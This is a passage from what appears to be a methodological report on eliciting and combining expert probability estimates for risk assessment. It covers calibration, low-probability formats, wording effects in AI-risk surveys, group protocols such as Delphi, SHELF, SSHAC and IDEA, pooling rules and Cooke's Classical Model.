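Some evidence supports the four-step question. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) ran three studies in which a total of 79 specialists estimated rates of infectious disease or numbers of marine animals. On average, ranges that should have contained the truth 80 percent of the time did so 68.1 percent of the time. The specialists were still overconfident, but much less so than those in most earlier studies. Two of the studies compared the four-step question with the three-point question and found that the four-step question had a moderate advantage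 of 0.61 standard deviations. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true advantage could be almost nothing.

The four-step question may help because people choose a similar range whatever confidence the analyst asks for. David Budescu and Ning Du found in 2007 that people forecasting share prices gave 90 percent ranges that were too narrow, 70 percent ranges that were about right and 50 percent ranges that were too wide. Someone who picks a range and then says they are 60 percent confident in it may be stating their confidence more accurately than someone who is asked for a 90 percent range.

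Short training can help too. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* found that less than 30 minutes of the more demanding of its training exercises modestly reduced overconfidence in a tournament where 153 business students made 52 forecasts about college football. However, those students, like weather forecasters, soon found out whether they were right.

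An analyst should not choose between experts by how sure they sound. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) found that, in forecasts for 100 research projects, more confident forecasters were less accurate and expertise in the field did not improve accuracy. An expert's stated confidence is still useful for rescaling that expert's range.

### Very small probabilities

People react differently to the same small probability when its format changes. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that "5 percent" generally seems like a smaller risk than "1 in 20", which seems smaller than "5 in 100". Below 1 percent, "1 in X" is often clearer because it avoids decimals, but some people read 1 in 700 as a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number.

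The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when people had to produce a probability themselves. In its survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent from any cause and 2 percent from AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in a lifetime and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. They then gave their own estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, for extinction from any cause, and by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million, for extinction from AI.

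The format may not explain all of this difference, because the follow-up also added the examples. People asked for percentages may think mainly of whole numbers from 1 to 99, whereas an example of 1 in 10 million makes very small answers seem normal. To separate the two effects, researchers could give one group the same rare-event examples as percentages and ask another group for answers as "1 in X" after showing them examples no rarer than 1 in 100.

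The lower answers are not necessarily closer to the truth. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which implies about a 1 in 13,000 chance of extinction in the 77 years before 2100, even without any danger from technology. Someone who thinks AI is harmless would still need a good reason to put the total risk at 1 in 15 million. Most respondents probably had no particular number in mind, only a feeling that extinction was unlikely, which they expressed differently in each format.

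Experts on AI and practised forecasters may be more resistant to this effect, since many had thought about the question beforehand. But even a small fraction of the effect would matter for a safety case. A change of format that lowered an expert's estimate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 could decide whether the risk meets a limit of 1 in 1,000. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". The institute had already listed finding and validating better methods among its aims in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

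A logarithmic scale gives small probabilities as much room as large ones. *The Improbability Scale* defines the improbability of an event as

IS = −log₁₀(p),

so each extra point makes the event ten times less likely. Rolling a seven with two dice scores 0.8, drawing a royal flush in five cards scores 5.8, and winning the Powerball jackpot scores 8.1. On a line with such comparisons marked, an expert can choose between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 without counting zeros. But a logarithmic scale is not neutral either. The middle of a scale from 0 to 10 is 1 in 100,000, while the middle of a percentage scale is 50 percent, and someone without a firm view may drift towards either.

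Comparison risks can also mislead if they cover a different period or outcome from the risk being estimated. A person's lifetime chance of dying from lightning is a poor guide to the chance that a company's model causes a disaster this year. For an important estimate, an analyst can ask in both formats, using comparison risks above and below the likely answer. If the expert cannot reconcile the two answers, the analyst can record a range, as with risk limits.

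### Wording in the survey of 2,778 AI researchers

In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave a median 5 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. This is one of the most quoted figures on AI risk. Katja Grace and colleagues described the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the question. All three versions in the table asked for the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity.

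| Cause named in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of an advanced AI system that then kills everyone is one way AI advances could cause human extinction. The probability in the last row should therefore be no higher than the one in the first, but its median was twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Naming a specific cause may have made disaster easier to imagine. The difference between the medians exaggerates the effect, and the means differ much less. People favour round numbers such as 5 and 10, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

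Wording had a larger effect on the dates. Researchers gave machines a 50 percent chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they were 69 years apart.

All three extinction questions asked for percentages. If AI researchers react to "1 in X" even slightly like the college graduates did, using that format could change their answers by much more than any of the differences in the table.

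Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, adapted the question in the first row for the audience of a talk at Harvard. They told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and offered seven ranges as answers. Before the talk, the median answer among 89 people was 40 to 60 percent. Most of the gap from the researchers' 5 percent probably reflects who chose to attend, since the talk was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the new assumption, the ranges and more than two years of AI progress could all have contributed. Six of the seven ranges were above 5 percent, and the lowest, "under 5%", covered very different beliefs, as did "below 1 percent" in the IST survey.

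AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already see AI as a threat to human existence. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answers to those questions could support alarming conclusions.

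A question can legitimately begin with an assumption as long as people report the assumption with the answer. The extinction questions in the table did not require respondents to assume that such machines would exist, so this part of the objection does not apply to the 5 percent figure. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. That is a good reason to ask, but it does not make the answers reliable estimates of the risk.

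Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey did not specify how extinction would happen, what the AI could do or when. A question about extinction can be clear without naming a mechanism, if it covers extinction from any cause. "Similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is much less clear. If people in 2100 were healthy and rich but AI systems made every important political decision, two respondents who knew this in advance could still disagree about whether it counted.

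Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis, and the survey did not ask them to support their predictions. An answer of "5 percent" therefore does not show whether the researcher spent an hour on the question or ten seconds.

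## Group protocols: Delphi, SHELF, SSHAC and IDEA

Six experts may give estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand, even when each is interviewed carefully. Engineers met this problem in the 1970s, when they began to calculate the risk of nuclear power plants. They and others have since developed group protocols, which are rules about who talks to whom, what the experts see of each other's answers, and whether they have to agree.

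### What nuclear engineers disagreed about

Norman Rasmussen's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first full analysis of how likely a severe reactor accident was and how much harm it would do. Commercial reactors had no record of core meltdowns to count, so Rasmussen's team divided the reactor into parts, estimated how often each part would fail, and combined the results. Where data were missing, engineers supplied their own probabilities, which could differ widely. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgement, reports that estimates of the chance that a section of high-quality steel pipe would burst in a given hour ran from about 5 in a million to 1 in 10 billion. Yet the team put the uncertainty in its final results at a factor of only 5.

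Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reviewed the study in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* and judged that factor too small. They accepted that the team had to use subjective probabilities, but wanted it to identify them clearly. In one calculation, Rasmussen's team estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail. A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If rods failed independently, all three would fail 1 time in a trillion. If every hundredth failure of one rod made the others fail too, all three would fail 1 time in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these two figures, 1 in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." An ordinary average would have been about 1 in 2 million, five hundred times higher.

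The NRC then told its staff to avoid the study's methods. It changed its mind after 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in the type of accident that Rasmussen's team had rated most probable.

The NRC's next large study, NUREG-1150, covered five American plants. For the first draft, in 1987, analysts gathered opinions informally, and most reviewers objected. The team started again with a formal procedure, which *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* describes as a response to those objections and to the criticism by Lewis and colleagues. The NRC lists six panels of 6 to 11 members each. Elicitation specialists trained the panels, and other experts briefed them on the evidence. The members discussed the evidence, had several weeks to study it, and then gave their probabilities in private interviews, with written reasons. The analysts averaged the answers, giving every expert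 equal weight.

The new procedure recorded the disagreements. In *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, Taylor (1990), the NRC's executive director, reported that a review committee chaired by the physicist Herbert Kouts thought the procedure much better than informal guessing, but was worried by one result for the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Some panel members thought molten fuel would almost always burn through the steel shell around the reactor, while others thought it almost never would. Accidents of this kind accounted for about 90 percent of the deaths in the plant's risk estimate.

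As with risk limits, an average is a poor summary of such a split. If three of six experts say 95 percent and three say 5 percent, the average is 50 percent. Replacing one of the experts who said 5 percent with another who says 95 percent would raise it to 65 percent. The Kouts committee noted that the combined result depended critically on who was on the panel.

Analysts working without a panel disagreed just as much. Two teams estimated the chance that operators would fail to start an emergency system within a few minutes. One put it at 2 percent for Peach Bottom, and the other at 0.01 percent for the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi. The committee found no important difference in control-room layout that could explain this 200-fold gap.

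### Which disagreements should disappear

*Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) distinguishes uncertainty, which observation removes, from ambiguity, which people remove by agreeing on what their words mean. In NUREG-1150, structural experts estimated the pressure at which a concrete containment building would fail, assuming that the pressure rose over hours. The project team later realised it also needed estimates for a rise within seconds, and extended the existing ones without going back to the panel. If half the experts had imagined hours and half seconds, their answers would have differed even if they agreed about how the concrete would behave. A protocol should expose such a misunderstanding before anyone averages the estimates.

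Differences should also shrink when experts share evidence, but the right answer may lie outside the range of their first estimates. An expert whose odds of an accident start at 1 to 99 moves to about 4 percent after a warning sign like the one described earlier. A colleague who starts with the same odds and sees a different but equally strong sign also moves to about 4 percent. If the signs are independent and the experts tell each other what they saw, the odds become 16 to 99, or about 14 percent, which no average of their two estimates could produce.

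Other disagreements remain because experts trust different theories or models, and a protocol that removes them makes the group look more certain than it is. The split over Peach Bottom needed more research, as the Kouts committee said. A later analysis led by the engineer Theo Theofanous concluded that the shell would almost certainly fail if the floor was dry but was very unlikely to fail if water covered it. A compromise estimate of 50 percent would have hidden how much the outcome depended on water.

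Experts may also converge out of conformity, because they defer to a senior colleague, want to avoid looking foolish, or assume that the majority must know something. Suppose the true value is 20 percent and five experts say 18, 20, 22, 50 and 60 percent, for an average of 34. If the two highest listen to the others and both move to 30, the average falls to 24. But if those two are famous professors and the other three move to 40 out of respect, the average rises to 46. The range of answers narrows in both cases, so convergence alone cannot show whether the group has learned anything.

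### Delphi

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, of the American research institute RAND, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s to reduce such social pressure. The experts never meet. Each answers a questionnaire alone and gives reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts may then revise their estimates. An expert whose estimate is far from the middle of the group's usually has to explain why. After two or more rounds, the facilitator reports the median or average of the final answers.

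In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a set amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their final answers from 167 to 360. Nobody could check whether the final answers were more accurate.

Anonymity in Delphi lets a junior engineer contradict a famous one and the famous one back down without embarrassment, but it also makes it hard to ask what somebody meant. Cooke and Goossens object that the traditional Delphi method collects only single best guesses, which do not show how uncertain each expert is. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) version avoids this by asking each expert for a probability distribution.

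Delphi does not require agreement, but organisers often treat it as the goal. The World Bank says the rounds typically continue until opinions are less spread out. A facilitator who follows that rule will nearly always report convergence, because the rounds continue until it occurs.

### SHELF

Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, for experts who can meet. The facilitator first gives everyone the same summary of the evidence. Each expert then privately states a range, a median and quartiles, or places chips in bins. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows the curves side by side. The experts then explain their differences face to face.

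In SHELF, the group must then agree on one distribution that represents what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing the members' first answers and hearing the discussion. The members do not have to hold that belief themselves.

Suppose three experts estimate how often ransomware attacks on hospitals succeed, and their medians are 2, 3 and 12 percent. The third expert has investigated two attacks in which criminals destroyed the hospital's backups. An impartial observer might doubt that two cases are strong evidence, but would not ignore them. The group might settle on a median of 4 percent, with a 5 percent chance that the true rate is above 15 percent. The third expert can accept this as a fair summary and still privately estimate 12 percent.

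Because the observer is imaginary, nobody can check what they would think. A forceful member can dominate the discussion of the observer's views as easily as any other. The private first estimates provide some protection, since a reader who has them can see whether the agreed curve left out somebody's view.

### SSHAC

Two competing sets of earthquake estimates led to the SSHAC process. For the Peach Bottom plant and the Surry plant in Virginia, the NRC had one set from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and another from the electricity industry's research institute. Both teams had questioned experts using formal methods, but these differed in important ways. The NRC considered both fundamentally sound and reported the results separately.

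The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Robert Budnitz, who had co-written the 1978 review, set out to explain why seismic hazard studies could differ so much. It concluded in 1997 that many of the worst pitfalls were procedural rather than technical. Its guidance became the model for such studies in the United States. The NRC added practical advice after 15 years of use, and *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) revised the guidance again.

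SSHAC gives experts separate roles. Resource experts present data, proponents argue for a particular model, and evaluators must set aside their own favourite theories and assess all the models. Contributions are not anonymous. Studies are run at one of four levels of effort, and a typical Level 3 study has three workshops. At the first, participants review the data and identify the most important questions. At the second, proponents defend their models against challenges. The evaluators then weight the models and present preliminary results at the third, where others can question them. A separate review panel follows the work from the start.

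The evaluators must represent "the center, body, and range of the technically defensible interpretations", in the words of an American standard quoted by Sandia National Laboratories. This means including the most credible view, the bulk of reasonable opinion and unusual but defensible views. Suppose one model gives a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of shaking stronger than a plant can withstand, and another gives 1 in 1,000. If the evaluators give them weights of 70 and 30 percent, the mean is about 1 in 2,700. The final report would show the mean and both models' results.

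These weights need not match the share of panel members who hold each view. The 1997 guidance suggested that if one member of a five-person panel holds an opinion that only one specialist in a hundred shares, that opinion might get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. Later guidance puts more emphasis on whether a view is defensible than on how many people hold it. Under both, the result depends less on who was invited and more on the evaluators' judgement.

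### IDEA

The IDEA protocol came largely from researchers at the University of Melbourne, and its name lists its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Each expert first studies the question and answers privately, usually in the four-step format. The facilitator then shows the group all the answers under code names. The experts discuss the differences in person or online, share sources and check that they understand the question the same way. They then give a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these, often as a simple average. The analyst can also choose another method, such as weighting the experts by past performance.

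IDEA doesn't require experts to agree or to defend an estimate as their own. But code names offer limited protection in a small group, where colleagues may recognise each other's opinions. Murray and colleagues chose IDEA for their estimates of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

The table compares the four protocols, including what would happen to a panel as evenly split as the Peach Bottom experts.

| | Delphi | SHELF | SSHAC | IDEA |
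|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who talks to whom | Each expert writes to the facilitator | All the experts talk together | Proponents argue before evaluators | Experts talk in groups |
| What is anonymous | Estimates and reasons | Nothing after the first private estimates | Nothing | Estimates |
| What they must agree on | Nothing, though organisers often hope for convergence | What an impartial observer would believe | Which views are defensible, and their weights | The meaning of the question |
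| What comes out | Median or average of the last round | One agreed distribution | Mean and range from weighted models | Combined second estimates |
| What happens to an even split | The middle value may represent nobody | The curve can have two peaks if the group accepts that | Both models remain visible | The average hides it unless the analyst also reports individual answers |

### Effects on spread and on accuracy

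Safety analysts give combined judgements more weight than those of one person, as Rae and Alexander (2017) observe in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*. To find out whether group protocols deserve that weight, researchers need questions with known answers. They also have to separate the accuracy of the group's average from the accuracy of its members. If *m* is the average of the estimates *xᵢ* and *t* is the truth, then

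(m − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − m)².

The squared error of a group's average answer equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their answers. Suppose three experts say 10, 20 and 60 percent, and the truth is 20. Their average is 30, so the group's squared error is 100, while the members' average squared error is 567. If all three switch to 30 just to agree, the members' average squared error falls to 100, but the group's error does not change. A finding that individuals became more accurate after discussion is therefore weak evidence that they learned anything from it, unless the group's average also became more accurate.

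In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested how seeing other people's answers affects estimates. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, to estimate quantities such as the number of crimes in Switzerland, answering each question five times. Between rounds, some students saw the group's average or everyone's answers, and others saw nothing. Among those who saw other answers, estimates moved closer together and the students became more confident, but the groups' averages did not become significantly more accurate.

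In 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola studied estimates made by 1,360 people in online networks. When everyone had the same number of contacts and saw those contacts' average answer, the group's estimate improved over the rounds, because people with poor first answers revised them more. When one person was connected to everyone else, the group drifted towards that person's answer, whether it was good or bad.

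Participants in these experiments shared their numbers but not their reasons, whereas participants in Delphi and the other protocols share both. In Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of the Delphi experiments, Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in 2 and about equal in 2. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in 5 studies, less accurate in 1 and tied in 2. These counts favour Delphi but do not show how much more accurate it was, and many of the participants were students answering questions outside any field of expertise.

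A larger experiment by Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong in 2011 found a small advantage for Delphi. They assigned 227 people to 44 groups, 11 for each of four methods, and asked ten factual questions with percentages as answers. Delphi was more accurate than ordinary meetings on two questions and equal on eight, but the overall difference was not significant. Delphi also beat the simple average of the participants' first estimates. A third method, in which people wrote down estimates, discussed them and then estimated again, hardly improved on that average.

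Other researchers have found more benefit in conversation. In 1973, David Gustafson and colleagues compared several procedures for estimating probabilities. Groups whose members estimated alone, talked and estimated again were the most accurate, and groups that exchanged only written estimates, as in Delphi, were the least accurate. In 2018, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported asking an audience of 5,180 people to answer general-knowledge questions alone and then agree on answers in groups of five. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual first answers. This supports the idea behind SHELF that a group can agree on a good estimate, but it also shows the value of using several groups. SHELF usually has only one, so there is no other group to correct its errors.

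The Great Barrier Reef study is the most direct comparison of first and second estimates under IDEA. Hemming and colleagues randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups, which worked remotely. Both individual and group estimates improved after discussion. The improvement in group estimates is more informative because conformity alone could not have produced it. Pooled estimates also outperformed individual ones almost every time. Part of the gain came from clearing up ambiguous wording, so discussion might help less in a study with better questions at the start.

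Changing answers a lot after discussion does not necessarily improve them a lot. In 2024, Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues used a similar protocol to predict whether findings in early COVID-19 papers would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. Beginners changed their answers significantly more than experienced participants. After discussion, beginners classified 69 percent of the tested claims correctly and experienced participants 61 percent, but with only 29 repeated studies, the difference could easily be due to chance.

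There is good evidence that structured groups outperform a typical individual, moderate evidence that they outperform a simple average, and little evidence that any one protocol is best. Almost all of this evidence comes from questions with ordinary answers. In *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe conclude that invalid probability judgements are common where people lack background data or feedback on outcomes. People estimating the probability of AI catastrophe lack both, and discussion can only spread what the group's members already know.

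### Choosing and running a panel

EFSA's *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment* (2014) covers Delphi, the Sheffield method (SHELF) and Cooke's method of weighting experts by performance. It assigns a working group to define the problem, a steering group to choose the experts and the protocol, and an elicitation group to run the sessions. This separation makes it harder for people who want a particular answer to choose both the question and the experts.

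SHELF facilitators usually work with about four to eight experts, because everyone has to take part in the discussion. A remote protocol can include more, but extra members help less when they have similar training and make similar mistakes. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from 6 experts to 12 reduces the expected squared error of the average by only about 7 percent. Adding one person with a different background often helps more than adding six from the same field.

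The Kouts committee found that the NUREG-1150 panels had too many analysts and too few engineers with practical experience, and more people who used data than produced it. For an AI model that might help with biological attacks, the equivalent would be a panel of risk modellers that includes nobody who has grown a virus.

NRC guidance from 1996 on nuclear waste calls for experts who have relevant knowledge, have shown that they can apply it, and together represent a wide range of independent opinions. They must also be willing to attach their names publicly to their judgements and disclose possible conflicts of interest. Excluding everyone with such a conflict could leave a panel without the people who know the system best. SSHAC's separate roles offer a way around this, since a developer's engineers could present test results and answer questions while people without a stake in the product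 supply the probabilities.

The time and effort required vary widely. Many of NUREG-1150's experts had to produce several thousand numbers each, with written reasons, and the Kouts committee doubted that anyone would repeat such an exercise in the next several years. A Level 3 SSHAC study of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States ran from 2008 to 2011. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues suggest that cost and practical difficulty may explain why most elicitation in conservation remains informal. Sahlin et al. (2024) report in *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that EFSA has taught a less demanding, semi-formal method that existing working groups can use.

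Some questions don't need an expert panel. *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024) describes expert judgement as often necessary when data are sparse or do not apply, when uncertainty is great, or when a problem is too complex to model accurately. NUREG-1150's experts were sharply divided over how the seals on a reactor's main coolant pumps would fail, and the Kouts committee was uneasy about relying on their opinions because engineers could have tested the seals.

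## Combining several experts' numbers

A Delphi or IDEA exercise produces an estimate from each expert, but the decision-maker usually wants a single figure. Pooling combines the experts' probabilities into one by a rule. Suppose five experts put the annual probability of the same harm at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 3 and 10 percent, and a regulator has set a risk threshold of 2 percent a year. The table shows the results of applying four common rules to these estimates. In the table, odds are the probability that the harm happens divided by the probability that it does not.

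| Rule | Method | Pooled probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the five probabilities and divide by five | 2.9 percent | Too risky |
| Median | Take the middle answer | 1 percent | Acceptable |
| Geometric mean of odds | Multiply the five odds, take the fifth root and convert back to a probability | 1.1 percent | Acceptable |
| Extremized geometric mean | Raise the pooled odds to a power above 1, here 1.5 | 0.12 percent | Acceptable |

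Extremizing moves a pooled probability away from 50 percent, so it makes a small probability even smaller. Anyone who sees the estimates before choosing a rule for combining them can pick the rule that gives the verdict they want, so the analyst should fix the rule before collecting any estimates.

### What each rule assumes

The arithmetic mean makes sense if one expert has the right model of the harm and nobody knows which. If each of the five has a one in five chance of being right, the probability of the harm is 2.9 percent. High answers strongly affect the mean. The expert who said 10 percent contributes about two thirds of the total, and without that expert the mean would be 1.15 percent, below the threshold.

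The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. If the most worried expert had said 90 percent instead of 10, the median would still be 1 percent, while the mean would rise to 19 percent. This protects well against a misplaced decimal point, but it also loses the warning if that expert is the only one who has noticed a flaw.

The geometric mean of odds suits experts who have all seen the same evidence and who are as likely to overestimate the odds by a given factor as to underestimate them by that factor. Very low answers strongly affect it. If the least worried expert had said 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, the geometric mean would fall from 1.1 to 0.07 percent, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change. A single answer of zero would make the pooled probability zero, whatever the other four experts said.

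Extremizing assumes that each expert knows something the others don't. If two forecasters both say 80 percent for different reasons, someone who knew both reasons should probably go higher. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues found that extremizing improved pooled forecasts of world events. For rare harms, however, it can move the estimate in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, two experts each saw a different warning sign and went from a base rate of 1 percent to 4 percent, while the two signs together justified about 14 percent. Extremizing their 4 percent with a power of 1.5 lowers it to 0.8 percent, but a correct adjustment would have raised it, towards 50 percent.

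### Properties that conflict

Ideally, pooling the experts' totals would give the same total risk as pooling their numbers for each route to the harm and adding up the results. Suppose one expert puts the probability of harm at 1 percent from an accident and 9 percent from an attack, and another says 9 percent and 1 percent. Both totals are 10 percent. Averaging gives 5 percent for each route, which also adds up to 10 percent. The geometric mean gives 3 percent for each route and 90 percent for no harm. These add up to only 96 percent, so the analyst has to scale them up to 100, and the total risk becomes 6.25 percent instead of 10.

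The order of pooling and updating on new evidence should also not affect the result. Suppose two experts say 1 and 20 percent, and a test then gives a result that is four times more likely if the harm is coming than if it is not. Averaging first and then updating gives 32 percent, while updating each expert's number first and then averaging gives 27 percent. The geometric mean of odds gives 17 percent in either order.

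Averaging experts' probabilities keeps totals consistent, and geometric pooling handles new evidence consistently. With three or more possible outcomes, no reasonable rule does both unless it adopts one expert's probabilities.

Averages also cause trouble when analysts multiply them. Suppose one expert thinks that each of two safeguards fails 1 percent of the time, independently, and another thinks that each fails 50 percent of the time. An analyst who averages first gets 25.5 percent for each safeguard and 6.5 percent for both failing. Multiplying each expert's numbers first gives 0.01 percent and 25 percent, which average to 12.5 percent. The higher figure is correct if one of the experts is right, because the safeguards are then either both good or both bad.

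For a limit on the probability of a severe harm, the arithmetic mean is the best default. Expected deaths are proportional to probability, so the mean gives the right expected harm if any of the experts might be right. The means for separate routes to the harm also add up to the mean for the total, and one extremely confident optimist cannot pull the mean close to zero. Its main weakness is that it overstates the risk if the experts disagree mostly because of careless errors in the high answers. The analyst can report the mean with and without each expert, and examine the reasoning of anyone whose inclusion changes the decision.

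### Averaging ranges

When experts give ranges, analysts often average the lower limits and the upper limits separately. Suppose one expert's 90 percent range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi point out in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020) that averaging the limits gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the two probability distributions instead gives a range that covers both experts' values.

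Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "How to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, averaged experts' limits and checked the resulting ranges against known answers from 33 expert panels. In 18 panels, the answers fell outside the ranges, or bunched within them, so often that a statistical test would reject the ranges at the usual 5 percent level.

Averaging experts' limits is a poor method even for someone who only wants a best guess. In one panel that Cooke and colleagues examined, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distributions was close to the true number.

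### How the Classical Model sets weights

All of these rules can also give some experts more weight than others. Roger Cooke's Classical Model bases the weights on the experts' answers to seed questions. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes the method in detail.

For each seed question and each question of real interest, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, and the true answer should fall in them 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time. Call these expected shares *pₖ*, and call *sₖ* the share of the true answers that actually fell in each interval. The mismatch over *M* seed questions is

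D = 2M × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ).

The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch of at least *D* through bad luck. The analyst calculates it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near zero means luck is a very poor explanation for the expert's errors.

The information score rewards experts for narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers everyone's answers, and the true value if it is known, and usually extends it by 10 percent at each end. If *rₖ* is the share of this range that lies in each of the expert's four intervals, the score is

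Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ).

An expert whose distribution is flat across the whole range scores zero. On a scale from 0 to 100 percent, with a median of 50, limits of 30 and 70 score 0.55, 40 and 60 score 1.15, and 45 and 55 score 1.76. The analyst averages each expert's scores over the questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, but experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The table uses a cut-off of 0.05 and shows three imaginary experts who have answered ten seed questions.

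| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 50 percent |
| Boris | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 50 percent |
| Chen | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0 |

Six of Chen's ten ranges missed the true value, which no amount of precision can make up for. Boris's calibration score is half of Ana's, but he gets the same weight because his ranges are half as wide. Suppose Ana, Boris and Chen then give probabilities of 4, 2 and 0.1 percent that a certain loss will exceed $1 billion. The weighted average is 3 percent, while equal weights would give 2 percent.

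The analyst can choose the cut-off in advance, or use software to test each expert's calibration score as the cut-off and keep the one that gives the best pooled score. The combined score needs a cut-off to be a proper scoring rule in the long run.

The weights are less exact than they look. Ana's 0.83 is the highest score anyone can get on ten questions, because half a question can't fall in an interval. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who scored 0.83 and 0.39 although their answers differed only in four medians. The expert who scored 0.39 had named the exact true value in those four cases, and the scoring method counts an exact hit as falling in the interval below the median. The difference between 0.83 and 0.39 halves an expert's weight, but Hanea and Nane conclude that nobody should read much into it.

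The Classical Model is designed for quantities rather than yes-or-no events. A version for events exists, but it needs many more seed questions and the standard software does not include it. An analyst could use the usual version to ask experts what share of AI-assisted attacks will succeed, but not whether a catastrophe will happen. Also, 10 or 20 seed questions cannot show whether an expert is reliable about outcomes with a 1 in 1,000 chance.

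### Choosing seed questions

The method assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the questions that matter. General-knowledge questions make poor seed questions. In 1988, Cooke, Max Mendel and Wim Thijs found that experts' performance on almanac questions did not predict their performance in their own field.

Hanea and Nane think the best seed questions are predictions in the same field that can be checked soon after the elicitation, such as figures in an official report due the following month. The usual substitute is unpublished past data. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for a typical one-day workshop, up from the 8 to 10 that Cooke first suggested, and want them in the same format as the real questions. Specialists who help write the seed questions cannot serve on the panel.

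Good seed questions are hard to find for new dangers. For a parasite that had just appeared in a species of oyster, one team had to ask about related parasites and oysters. Someone studying AI-assisted biological attacks might ask about failure rates in ordinary laboratories, but an expert could know these well and still misjudge how much a chatbot would help a novice. Before the elicitation, the analyst can check whether the proposed seeds are worth using by asking whoever commissioned the study if they would trust an expert who did well on them over one who did badly.

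### Performance weights against equal weights

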